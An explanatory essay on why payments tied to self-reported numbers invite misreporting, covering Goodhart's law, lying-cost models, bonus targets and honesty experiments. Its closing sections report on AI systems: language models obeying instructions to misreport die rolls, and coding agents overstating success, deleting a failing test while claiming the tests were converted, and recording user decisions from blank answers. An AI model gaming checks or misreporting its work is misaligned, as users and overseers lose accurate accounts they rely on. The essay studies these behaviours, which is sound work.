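# Why Payouts Tied to Self-Reported Numbers Are Gamed, and How to Make Honest Reporting Pay

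## The setting: a private fact, a report and a payout

A self-reported payout is a payment whose size depends on a number that the recipient supplies. Lawyers bill for the hours they write down, employees claim the expenses they list, and taxpayers owe tax on the income they declare. Developers of AI systems create the same arrangement when they reward a model based partly on its own report that a task is complete or that an answer is probably right. The payer relies on the number because the recipient knows something that would be slow or expensive for the payer to learn. But the recipient gains from reporting a higher number (or, with taxes, a lower one) whether or not the underlying fact has changed.

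Economists study such arrangements as principal–agent problems. The principal pays and wants to know a fact or have a job done. The agent receives the pay, knows more than the principal, and chooses what serves its own payoff. An agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. For an AI system, the payment is usually training reward, and "chooses" may mean only that training makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent.

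Suppose a principal gives an agent ten tasks and cannot see how many the agent finishes. The agent finishes six, and this number is the private fact, θ. The agent then submits a report, r, and the principal pays according to a payout rule, a function that turns reports, and anything else the principal observes, into payment. Here the rule is $10 per task claimed, or t(r) = 10r, so a report of six earns $60 and a report of ten earns $100. Because the rule does not depend on θ, an agent earns the most by claiming ten, however many tasks they finished. If every agent claims ten, the principal learns nothing about anyone's work.

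Misreporting means giving a report that differs from what the agent knows or believes. An agent who miscounts and reports the wrong number in good faith has made a mistake, which is a different problem and needs different remedies. Both problems occur wherever people collect numbers by asking for them. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of nutrition research, where asking people what they eat is relatively easy but produces inaccurate figures and lets respondents make up answers.

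### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The idea that a number becomes unreliable once somebody attaches consequences to it has three well-known wordings. They differ slightly in meaning, though people quote them interchangeably.

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who spent many years at the Bank of England. In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" as soon as "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists this paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart was writing about monetary regularities. In the early 1970s, central banks had looked for the measure of the money supply that moved most steadily with national income, and had targeted it to control inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The breakdown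 was most extreme for the measures the banks had picked, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog. The account describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody lies. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) imagines a government that notices a real correlation between wedding ring sales, the weddings that follow them, and the births that follow the weddings. To slow population growth, it restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears because it depended on nobody interfering with ring sales.

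The American social scientist Donald Campbell, who Manheim thinks probably had the idea first, was more interested in how people behave. He held that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to track (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

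The version of Goodhart's law most people know is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appeared in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, and drew on a chapter about accountability by Keith Hoskin, who had Goodhart in mind. Strathern was writing about examinations, where a degree no longer helps much in telling one student from another once everyone expects students to get an upper second.

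Goodhart's sentence is about inference: a correlation seen yesterday may not survive today's policy. Campbell's is about behaviour, and the corruption it describes grows with use of the measure. Strathern's covers any measure, leaves out the mechanism, and replaces Campbell's matter of degree with an absolute "ceases". All three apply to the ten tasks. A principal who had watched reports track finished work when nothing depended on them would see the relationship fail after attaching $10 to each claim (Goodhart). Agents would inflate the count and perhaps neglect the work too (Campbell). A report of ten would no longer distinguish good workers from bad ones (Strathern). Campbell's wording is the closest to the subject here because it involves people who want the number to be high.

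### Two ways to raise a rewarded number

An agent who wants a higher number can misreport it, or change the work so that the number rises without advancing the principal's goal. With the ten tasks, the agent might pick the easiest ones or do just enough on each for it to count as finished. The agent then truthfully reports ten, but the finished tasks are of little value to the principal.

The measured quantity is a proxy, which the principal rewards in place of the goal. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, and misreporting is one form of it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system trained or told to score well does the same.

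Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, repeats an example from the organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas of gaming without any false report. New rules in 1993 required British local authorities to publish 152 indicators of their output. The indicator for help with elderly people's meals was the number of home helps. Some elderly people might have preferred a freezer and a microwave, but an authority could improve its score only by sending more home helps.

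Often the two go together. One of Campbell's cases was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a department solves. Departments under pressure to raise it misreported crimes by failing to record citizens' complaints, or by not recording them until they had solved the crime. They also altered the administration of justice itself by striking bargains in which a burglar caught in the act got a lighter sentence the more old burglaries he confessed to, though he may well not have committed all of them.

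A principal needs to know which of the two problems it faces, because fixing one may not fix the other. A payout rule that made honesty profitable would not have solved the problem with the home helps, and a better proxy doesn't stop agents from misreporting a number they write down themselves. Manheim therefore separates the design problem of finding metrics closer to the true goal from that of stopping the people measured from exploiting whatever gap remains.

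### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures more finely, into four variants. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, and their "regulator" corresponds to the principal here. A Goodhart effect, in their definition, occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between G and M to collapse.

Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise along with the goal. When a metric M equals the goal G plus noise, the cases with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a positive error. Suppose a large group of agents count their finished tasks honestly but inaccurately, and their errors vary as much from agent to agent as the true counts do. If the errors and true counts are independent and normally distributed, an agent whose report is four above average has, in expectation, finished only two more tasks than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard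 this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

The regressional case may not deserve Goodhart's name. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that picking basketball players by height will miss the best player, but taller players are still better on average, so the measure is no worse than it was before anyone used it. This objection seems fair, because the principal has expected too much of a noisy number, but the number's relationship to the goal has not collapsed.

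In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes M into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits, so the link between measured wind and damage changes at the top of the scale. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, adds that a proxy can work well under weak optimisation and then fail with little warning.

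Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a metric, or on something connected with it, and the goal does not change as a result. For example, carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving reward models, the learned scorers that stand in for human judgement in training a language model. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to score answers on length, and training against it will then produce longer answers that are no better.

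Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent whose goals differ from the regulator's and whose actions break the relationship between the metric and the regulator's goal. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, gives the example of aspiring professional basketball players, who might just lie about their height.

That example is already a self-reported payout, and such payouts invite the adversarial variant. Within that variant, Manheim and Garrabrant separate agents who happen to have conflicting goals from agents whose goals the regulator has changed by offering an incentive. They call the incentive case a Cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill. The incentive changes the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M, where M is the metric,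 so the agent now wants M for its own sake and looks for the easiest way to increase it. Breeding cobras takes some work, but when M is the agent's own report, the agent can change it directly without changing anything else. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who alters test scores, which they count as causal if the teacher is the regulator and adversarial if the teacher is somebody else's agent.

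When agents report their own numbers, the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law can appear first, because writing "ten" instead of "six" takes hardly any optimisation power. According to *Embedded Agency*, the variants tend to appear in a different order as optimisation power increases: regressional, causal, extremal and finally adversarial. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the adversarial variant aside on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate the proxy.

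*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* finds the adversarial category too broad and tries to separate out the case in which an agent has so much influence over the reporting that deceiving the principal is easier than achieving the goal. It also discusses executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, whose bonuses for higher reported earnings encouraged them to inflate the earnings statements. The same bonuses also encouraged decisions that favoured short-term gains over long-term profit.

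### Dominant strategies and truthful equilibria

With more than one agent, each agent's best report may depend on what the others report. Suppose two agents, A and B, work on the ten tasks together and finish six, which both know. The principal asks each of them separately how many they finished. For simplicity, each can report only the true six or a false ten. The table shows A's payment under three payout rules, and B's payments are the same with the roles swapped.

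| Payout rule | A's report | If B reports six | If B reports ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 per task claimed | six | $60 | $60 |
| | ten | $100 | $100 |
| $50 if the two reports match, otherwise nothing | six | $50 | $0 |
| | ten | $0 | $50 |
| Flat fee of $60 | six | $60 | $60 |
| | ten | $60 | $60 |

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for the agent whatever the others do. Under payment per claim, A's dominant strategy is to lie and report ten, because A gets $40 more from it in both columns.

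The matching rule has no dominant strategy, since A's best report is whatever B reports. It does have a truthful equilibrium, in which honesty is best for each agent provided the others are honest too. If A expects B to say six, A loses $50 by saying anything else, and the same goes for B. But if each expects the other to say ten, saying ten is best for both, and the principal pays the same $100 in total for a false answer.

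Under the flat fee, honesty is a dominant strategy only because every report earns the agent the same payout, whatever B does. Economists call a payout rule incentive-compatible if no agent gains by misreporting. The flat fee is incentive-compatible in the dominant sense, and the matching rule only in the equilibrium sense. The dominant sense is the stronger guarantee because the agent doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do.

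### Catching the lie or removing the gain

A principal who wants true reports can keep the payout rule and punish the lies that come to light, which is deterrence by detection. Claiming ten tasks instead of six still brings in an extra $40, so the agent's expected loss from being caught must exceed $40. If the principal checks one report in five, and the agent cares only about the average result, then an agent caught lying must lose more than $200, including the returned overpayment. This works only if the principal can sometimes establish the fact, and how well it works depends on how good the checks are.

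The alternative is to change the payout rule so that a false report earns no more than a true one. The principal then doesn't need to catch anyone. Under the flat fee, an agent who falsely reports ten gains nothing, even if the lie is never discovered.

Removing the gain by paying a flat fee leaves the agent with no financial reason to finish any task. The principal also has to know everything the agent stands to gain. If the agent hopes a report of ten will lead to a promotion, the flat fee removes only the smaller part of the temptation, and the agent may claim ten anyway.

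## Why paying on a reported number pushes the number away from the truth

At $10 per claimed task, the most profitable report is always ten, yet many people who had finished six would claim seven or eight, or admit to six. Economists explain this by assuming that lying has drawbacks of its own. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists several. A later check, such as a random tax audit, may expose the lie and lead to a penalty. Falsifying the evidence may take work, as when a manager spends time doctoring the accounts. And some people dislike lying even when nobody can catch them.

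Suppose the principal pays b dollars for each unit reported, and a lie costs the agent (k/2)(r − θ)², where θ and r are again the true number and the report, and k sets how expensive lies are. The agent then chooses r to maximise

br − (k/2)(r − θ)²

Each small increase in the report earns b per unit and adds k(r − θ) per unit to the cost of the lie. The agent keeps going until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, so the best report is

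r = θ + b/k

With b = 2 and k = 0.5, an agent inflates the report by b/k = 4 units. An agent who produced 6 units reports 10, and one who produced 20 reports 24. The 4 false units bring in $8 and cost the agent the equivalent of $4, so the agent ends up $4 better off than with an honest report.

Because the cost grows with the square of the lie, a small lie costs very little. The first false unit costs 25 cents and earns $2. So however little the principal pays per unit, some exaggeration is worthwhile. Not everyone's conscience works like this. Someone who minds telling even a tiny lie has a fixed cost of lying, and tells the truth if that cost is more than the $4 gain.

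### When lies become cheap

The inflation grows without limit as k falls toward zero. At $2 per unit, it is 20 when k is 0.1 and 200 when k is 0.01. Most reports have a ceiling, though. In the ten-task example with b = 2, the inflation is four when k is 0.5. Everyone who finished at least six tasks then reports ten, and the principal can no longer tell these agents apart, but an agent who finished five tasks reports nine and can still be identified. When k is 0.2, the inflation is ten, so even an agent who finished no tasks reports ten, and the reports contain no information.

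A principal who expects exaggeration will discount what agents claim. In Kartik's model, agents exaggerate anyway, because the principal would discount an honest claim too. One of Kartik's examples is stock analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations of a company's shares when their firm does underwriting business with that company, although their pay and reputation also depend on accuracy.

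In this model, a ceiling on claims prevents full honesty at any k. Each agent has to claim more than agents with slightly lower true values, but those near the top run out of higher claims, so the agents with the highest true values all make the top claim. When k is very large, this group is small and everyone else stays close to the truth. As k approaches zero, almost everybody joins the group. Even then, agents can word the same top claim in different ways, which can convey some rough information if their interests are close enough to the listener's, but none if every agent wants to pass for the best.

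Skill at lying also enters the formula through k. An agent who finds it half as hard to make a false number look right has half the k, and inflates twice as much for the same pay. Frankel and Kartik (2019) call this skill "gaming ability" in *Muddled Information*. An unchanged payout rule can therefore go wrong as agents get better at exploiting it. An AI system may have no aversion to lying, in which case its k depends on how hard it is to find a false report that scores well, and on any penalty that training attaches to such a report. A more capable optimiser finds these reports more easily, so it acts like an agent with a smaller k.

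### Targets and bonuses

Many payout rules have a threshold: the agent gets a bonus B for reporting at least some target, and nothing extra otherwise. An agent who falls short by d units can lie up to the target at a cost of (k/2)d². That is worthwhile if the bonus is larger, which means that d must be less than

√(2B/k)

With B = 100 and k = 2, the distance is 10. If the target is 50 units, a worker who produced 43 exaggerates by seven, at a cost of $49, and collects $100. A worker who produced 38 would need a lie costing $144, so he reports 38. Workers who produced 50 or more have no reason to exaggerate. The reports therefore bunch at 50, with a gap just below it, and a principal who plots them can see that something is wrong but not who lied.

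*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a company whose accounts looked much like this. Over five years, the only planned figure it achieved was net income, which determined the bonuses. Revenue and expenses missed their planned levels by at least 10 per cent. Managers usually cut research and investment to reach the income figure, so some of the adjustment came from changes in actual spending.

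Jensen, an economist at Harvard Business School, was writing about corporate budgets, which many firms use as bonus targets. Managers at one heavy-equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that they could book the sales in the right quarter, then finished assembling them in a warehouse near the customer. The managers got their bonuses, but the company made less money. Other cases were fraud. At the Korean unit of Lernout & Hauspie, a speech-technology firm, auditors found that 70 per cent of the nearly $160 million in sales reported over about ten months was fictitious. One executive at the unit had earned $25 million in bonuses tied to sales targets.

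A threshold can also make agents report too little. Once a manager is sure to miss this year's target, a worse result doesn't reduce the bonus and makes next year's target easier to reach. Jensen saw managers at a manufacturer announce a 10 per cent price rise for 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order early. When it became clear in November that they would still miss the target, they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. Managers who have already passed the target may also hold back some of the excess. The grocery company Kroger said that executives at its Ralphs chain had put income above budget into other accounts instead of reporting it.

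Targets also distort the information used to set them. A manager who will earn a bonus for reaching next year's target wants a low one, so he or she understates what the business can do. Senior managers expect this and demand more than they think possible. Neither side has a reason to give an honest forecast, although the firm needs one to coordinate its departments.

Jensen's remedy is to take targets out of pay and make pay linear in performance. Managers would then have no reason to move sales between years. If the rate is the same in both years, a sale brought forward from January to December adds to this year's pay exactly what it takes from next year's. Managers would also have no reason to haggle over the budget, since it would no longer affect anyone's pay. But Jensen goes too far in claiming that purely linear pay gives people no incentive to lie. Under linear pay, every agent exaggerates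 by b/k, as the formula r = θ + b/k shows.

Which rule leads to more lying depends on how close workers' true output is to the target. A $100 bonus for reaching 50 units works out to $2 per unit. With k = 2, a piece rate of $2 leads each worker to exaggerate by one unit. The target leads to lies of up to ten units, but only from workers who are within ten units below it. If workers' true output is spread evenly over a range that includes those ten units, the target causes more total exaggeration than the piece rate only when the range is narrower than 50 units. Firms usually set targets near the limit of what people can achieve, which favours Jensen's side of the argument.

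The economists Cadsby, Song and Tapon tested the claim in a laboratory in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*. Participants played seven rounds of an anagram game, with no monitoring and no punishment, and earned money under a target, a piece rate or a tournament. They found about the same number of words under all three schemes, but over-claiming was significantly more common under the target, whether measured by false words, rounds with a false claim or people who ever made one. Participants were also more likely to over-claim the closer they were to the target, as the threshold formula implies. The result supports Jensen on targets, though Cadsby and colleagues point out that the argument for linear pay holds only if something deters lying. If nothing did, a piece rate would lead to unlimited false claims, whereas an agent facing a target has no reason to claim more than the target.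 So it would be risky to apply the result from students with a conscience to an agent with k near zero.

### Inflation that the principal can subtract

Exaggeration doesn't have to mislead anyone. If every agent has k = 0.5 and the principal knows this, each report is four units too high, and the principal can subtract four to get the true number. It can also pay 2(r − 4) instead of 2r. The agents still add four, because the rate per unit hasn't changed, but they now receive $2 for each unit they actually produced. The measure has become a target and is still a good measure, contrary to Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law.

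The agents, however, are worse off, because each still bears the $4 cost of the lie and gets nothing for it. None can safely stop, since an agent who reported truthfully would lose $8 in pay.

Almost half a century after stating his law, Charles Goodhart returned to it to work out such corrections for scores computed from several features, such as a borrower's credit score. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, imagine a statistician who fits a model to honest historical data and publishes it. Future applicants then change their features to raise their scores. Suppose two features have weights of 3 and 1, and changing either by an amount *a* costs an applicant *a*², which corresponds to k = 2. Applicants raise the first feature by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, so their scores rise by 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5. In general, this upward bias is the sum of the squared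 weights divided by k. In this example, the statistician can remove it by lowering the model's constant term by 5 without changing the weights.

A constant correction fails if an applicant's cost of changing a feature depends on the percentage change, which may be more realistic for company accounts. Large firms then add more than small ones, so the principal has to correct by adjusting the weights. Suppose each true unit deserves $1.50, and a rate of $1 per reported unit leads agents to inflate their reports by 50 per cent. A principal who pays that rate pays $1.50 per true unit, which is the right amount.

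Spreading the weight across features also reduces the effort applicants waste on manipulation, because that effort grows with the sum of the squared weights. A score with a weight of 3 on one feature leads each applicant to put twice as much effort into manipulation as a score with a weight of 1.5 on each of two features. Machine-learning methods such as ridge regression already limit the sum of squared weights to keep a model from fitting noise, which also reduces the bias. But Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will limit the weights less than a planner who also counts the applicants' wasted effort.

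All these corrections require the statistician to know what manipulation costs. For more complicated cases, Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general procedure. For each candidate model, the statistician calculates how the people in the historical data would have changed their features in response to it, then chooses the model that predicts best from the altered data.

### Inflation that differs from agent to agent

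Lying is harder for some workers than for others, and a higher k means it is harder. Suppose one worker with k = 0.5 produces 6 units and another with k = 2 produces 9. At $2 per unit, the first adds 4 and the second adds 1, so both report 10. Subtracting the same amount from both reports can't show who produced more. At $1 per unit, they would report 8 and 9.5, which is the right order. At $4, they would report 14 and 11, so the less productive worker would appear to have produced more.

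In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik prove a general version of this. As the reward for a high number increases, the number becomes more informative about people's gaming ability and less informative about what they would have done without the reward. A high report could result from good work or skilled lying, and a larger reward makes lying the more likely explanation.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out how steeply a principal should pay under a linear payout rule if it wants pay to match true output. Suppose each true unit deserves $1, so the ideal payment is θ, and the principal's loss is the squared difference between the actual payment and θ. The principal pays b per reported unit plus a constant, and each agent adds b/k to its report. Let g = 1/k be the agent's gaming ability, and suppose θ and g vary independently across agents,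 each with a variance of 1.

A naive principal finds that reports matched the truth before any money depended on them, and sets b = 1. Reports then become θ + g, and half of their variation comes from gaming. A new regression of true output on reports gives a slope of 0.5. If the principal then sets b = 0.5, agents game less, and the next regression gives 0.8. Repeated corrections settle at 0.68, where b equals the slope estimated from the resulting data.

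The principal does better with a slope of 0.59. The table gives the average squared error at each slope, using the best constant for each.

| Payout rule | Payment per reported unit | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reports and pay everyone the average | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best slope | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Slope that fits its own data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Naive slope | 1 | 1.00 |

At a slope of 0.68 the principal is making the best use of the reports it receives, so lowering the slope slightly barely reduces accuracy. But the lower slope also gives agents less reason to game, which improves the reports. If the reduction is small enough, this improvement always outweighs the loss. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best slope is lower than any positive slope that fits the data it produces, whatever the correlation between output and gaming ability.

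The gain in the table is only about 9 per cent of the remaining error, and most of the improvement over the naive rule comes from getting to 0.68. The gain can be much larger if good liars tend to be bad workers. For example, sellers who pay for fake reviews may also sell worse products. In extreme cases, the self-fitting slope is nearly useless while the best slope is nearly perfect.

To use the lower slope, the principal has to keep to it after the agents respond. Once they have responded to 0.59, a regression on their reports gives 0.74, so the principal could pay more accurately by breaking its promise. If agents expect that, they game more, and the slope drifts back to 0.68. Competition also pushes the slope back up. A bank that gave credit scores less weight than the data justified would lose out to other banks, even if all banks would get better information by giving the scores less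 weight together.

Frankel and Kartik's result also assumes that the principal has no interest in gaming ability. A college may value it, though, if it thinks that a student who is good at preparing for one test will be good at preparing for later ones. In the worked example, the best slope is above the self-fitting one if the principal puts more than about 38 per cent of the weight on gaming ability. This exception seems unlikely to matter much for self-reported numbers, since few principals want people who are good at exaggerating.

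Hennessy and Goodhart note that their principal can eliminate the error, while Frankel and Kartik's cannot because the agents in that model differ from one another. I expect such differences to be usual when agents report the number themselves, because some are more troubled by lying or more afraid of getting caught than others.

### The price of a flat payment

Some payout rules leave the agent with nothing to gain from lying. If every false unit costs the agent at least $3, paying $2 per reported unit makes honesty the best choice. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, studied two parties who share risk when one has an uncertain income and can falsify it at a cost. For a broad class of costs, the best contract that prevents all falsification treats low incomes alike, and above some level its terms rise with income by less than one for one.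 They also found that the best contract overall may allow some falsification, though not at the highest incomes.

With squared costs, only a flat payment stops lying completely, since setting b = 0 in the formula gives r = θ. But the payment per unit may also be the agent's reason to work. Suppose producing θ units costs the agent (c/2)θ² in effort. The agent works until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which gives θ = b/c, and then adds b/k to the report. With b = 2, c = 0.25 and k = 0.5, the agent produces eight units and reports 12. Halving the rate to $1 halves both output and the overstatement, so the agent produces four units and reports six. At a rate of zero, the agent reports truthfully but produces nothing.

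People often do some work for a fixed wage. The formula leaves out whatever motivates them to do it, so it overstates how much work is lost by paying them a flat amount. Cadsby and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants who were paid a lump sum and asked to do their best lied less about their performance than participants who were given a target.

Where effort does depend on the rate, the principal has to weigh the extra work against the extra lying. Let each true unit be worth v to the principal, and suppose that it also pays a fixed salary just large enough to make up for the agent's costs of working and lying, so that in the end it bears both. Its net gain is

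vb/c − b²/(2c) − b²/(2k)

which is highest at b = vk/(k + c). If v = 3, the best rate is $2, and the net gain is $12. Paying the full $3 would raise output from eight units to 12, but it would also raise the lie from four units to six and cut the gain to $9. The principal does best to put up with four false units.

If lying costs a tenth as much, so that k falls to 0.05, the best rate drops to 50 cents. The agent then produces two units but still reports 12, and the principal's gain falls from $12 to $3.

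## How often people and AI systems misreport when their own word is paid

No principal knows an agent's k in advance, but experimenters can find out how much people mind lying by paying them according to what they report about a number only they have seen. In the usual design, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the result and earns more for a higher number. Nobody can prove any single report false, so a participant who cares only about money should always report the highest number. But the experimenters know how often each number should come up, and can compare that with the whole group's reports.

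*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, they took home 62 cents.

Suppose participants are paid a dollar for each spot they report on a die roll. Honest reports average 3.5 and always claiming six gives 6, so people who take a quarter of the possible gain report about 4.1 on average. That average could come from a quarter of participants always claiming six, or from three-quarters adding one to any roll below six, with the rest telling the truth in either case. Abeler and colleagues therefore report how much money people passed up rather than how many lied. Honest mistakes are unlikely to explain the excess, because someone who misreads a die should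 err downwards about as often as upwards.

The pattern changed little when payments were 500 times larger or when participants reported up to 50 times in a row. The payment result fits poorly with the lying-cost formula, in which the lie grows in proportion to the pay, so a 500-fold increase should lead almost everyone to report the top number.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out what holds people back from lying. In one, participants drew from an urn in which either 10 or 60 per cent of the draws paid the higher amount. The share who lied upwards was almost 30 percentage points larger when 60 per cent did. A dislike of lying that depends only on the distance between the report and the truth can't explain this, because a person with a low draw tells the same lie in both cases. But a high report looks less suspicious when high draws are common.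 In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the experimenters could recover the true result. Participants exaggerated less, even though a double-blind procedure was meant to reassure them that a lie would have no material consequences.

Abeler and colleagues ruled out all but two of the explanations they tested. Both remaining explanations combine a dislike of lying with a wish to be seen as honest. A principal can use the second motive by making it hard to lie without losing a good reputation.

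### Tax returns

Unlike die rolls, which involve small sums and no penalties, Danish tax returns involve real incomes, and auditors can check them person by person. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half.

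Employers and banks in Denmark report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, so a taxpayer who leaves them out contradicts a record the authority already holds. The auditors found that only about 0.3 per cent of this kind of income was evaded. Around two-fifths of the income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment, was missing. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income.

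An audit can show that income is missing, but not why. Self-employed people have more complicated accounts than employees and can get them wrong in good faith, and people who don't mind evading tax may prefer work that makes it easy. In the second stage of the experiment, the following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves. Those who got a letter declared more self-reported income, while income reported by third parties did not change. A threat doesn't teach anyone the tax rules, so at least some of the missing income had probably been left out on purpose, although a letter might make an honest taxpayer check the figures more carefully. The two-fifths figure may be too low, since auditors can miss cash payments that left no trace.

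Kleven and colleagues also found that higher marginal tax rates increased evasion only slightly. As with the dice, the amount at stake mattered less than the formula suggests. Evasion depended far more on whether somebody else had reported the same number.

### Telling a machine to report

A person who would not write down a false number may be willing to let a machine do it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments that tested this. In the first, 597 participants each had ten die rolls to report and earned one cent for every spot reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them and were randomly assigned a way to instruct it. One group wrote a rule for what to report for each roll, another picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to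 learn from, and the third set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Through an explicit rule | about 75% |
| Through a choice of training examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much each method makes a person spell out. Someone who writes a rule has to type that a two should be reported as a six, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the program work out how to make the money and never has to state a false number.

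This makes it hard to say exactly what the dial measured. A participant who chose profit may have meant the program to lie, or may have preferred not to think about it. Confusion over the wording does not seem to be the cause, since the result was the same when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial to refer only to how much priority profit should get. The distinction hardly matters to a principal who pays on the report, because the false reports cost just as much either way.

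In later experiments, people gave a large language model written instructions instead of setting a dial. The 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and machines got no more of these requests than humans did. When the instructions asked for full cheating, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time, although they earned more by complying. The machines complied 93 per cent of the time (79 per cent for Llama 3.3, and 98 per cent each for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The gap remained when humans received the instructions written for machines and machines received those written for humans.

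The researchers repeated the test with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with about a quarter of the requests to declare nothing, and machines with about 60 per cent. This time, the people giving instructions told machines to declare slightly less income than they told human agents to declare, an average of 82.9 per cent against 85.0 per cent.

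Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity reduced misreporting less than an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best at the end of the user's message rather than in the developer's standing instructions. This is inconvenient for developers, because one general instruction is far easier to write than a separate ban for every task. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, usually refused to misreport after any of the warnings, but the warnings had less effect on the newer models.

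These experiments measured how often AI models obeyed instructions to misreport. The models gained nothing from lying, so the 93 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often they would misreport for a reward of their own. More than half the human assistants refused, so a principal loses a safeguard when the agent's assistant is a machine. All four models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models released in 2026.

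### Coding agents that describe their own work

The best evidence on how AI agents report their own work comes from programming. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and then tells the user what it did. Users often rely on this summary instead of checking the files, just as the principal with ten tasks relied on a count.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, looked for overstated success in about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, compared what each agent told the user with the results its tools had returned. The judge looked for claims of certainty about things the agent hadn't checked, errors left out of summaries, and claims of work or tests that never happened. A statement counted if it would mislead a reasonable user and the agent could easily have given an accurate one.

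The judge found overstated success in 34.7 per cent of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions, and in 5.7 per cent of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. The two groups had different users, tasks and habits of supervision, so there is no single rate at which coding agents overstate their success. Most of the SWE-chat sessions also used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was no longer new when the study came out.

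Most cases were mild. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not get past the page's login. It had written the link and seen the new version go live, so it had good reason to think the link worked, but it had not checked. Transluce classed only 1.8 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 per cent of its own sessions as severe.

The 1.8 per cent does not measure deliberate lying. The judge could find overstatement without evidence of intent, and could rate a case as severe for its consequences alone, for instance if untested code went live. Some of the milder cases may also have been deliberate.

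An agent's written reasoning sometimes helps show whether a false report was deliberate. In one session that Zhang describes, an agent had to convert a set of tests and deleted one that kept failing. It noted the deletion in its reasoning, but its summary told the user that the tests had been converted, with a tick beside the line, so an honest mistake is hard to believe. Another agent used a broken tool to ask a user sixteen questions, got sixteen blank answers, and then saved a list of decisions the user had supposedly made. This looks more brazen, but after each blank the agent had also written in its reasoning that the user picked a particular option, so we can't tell from the record whether it was lying or hadn't registered that the answers were blank.

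Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for points where a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 22.58 per cent of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early. That is about one case for every six sessions. In nearly half of the cases, the researchers' AI judge could not determine the cause from the record.

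This method misses every false report that the developer believed or silently corrected, and a principal should worry most about those. The figure therefore counts only the misreports that developers openly challenged. The two studies are also not independent, since more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues used came from SWE-chat.

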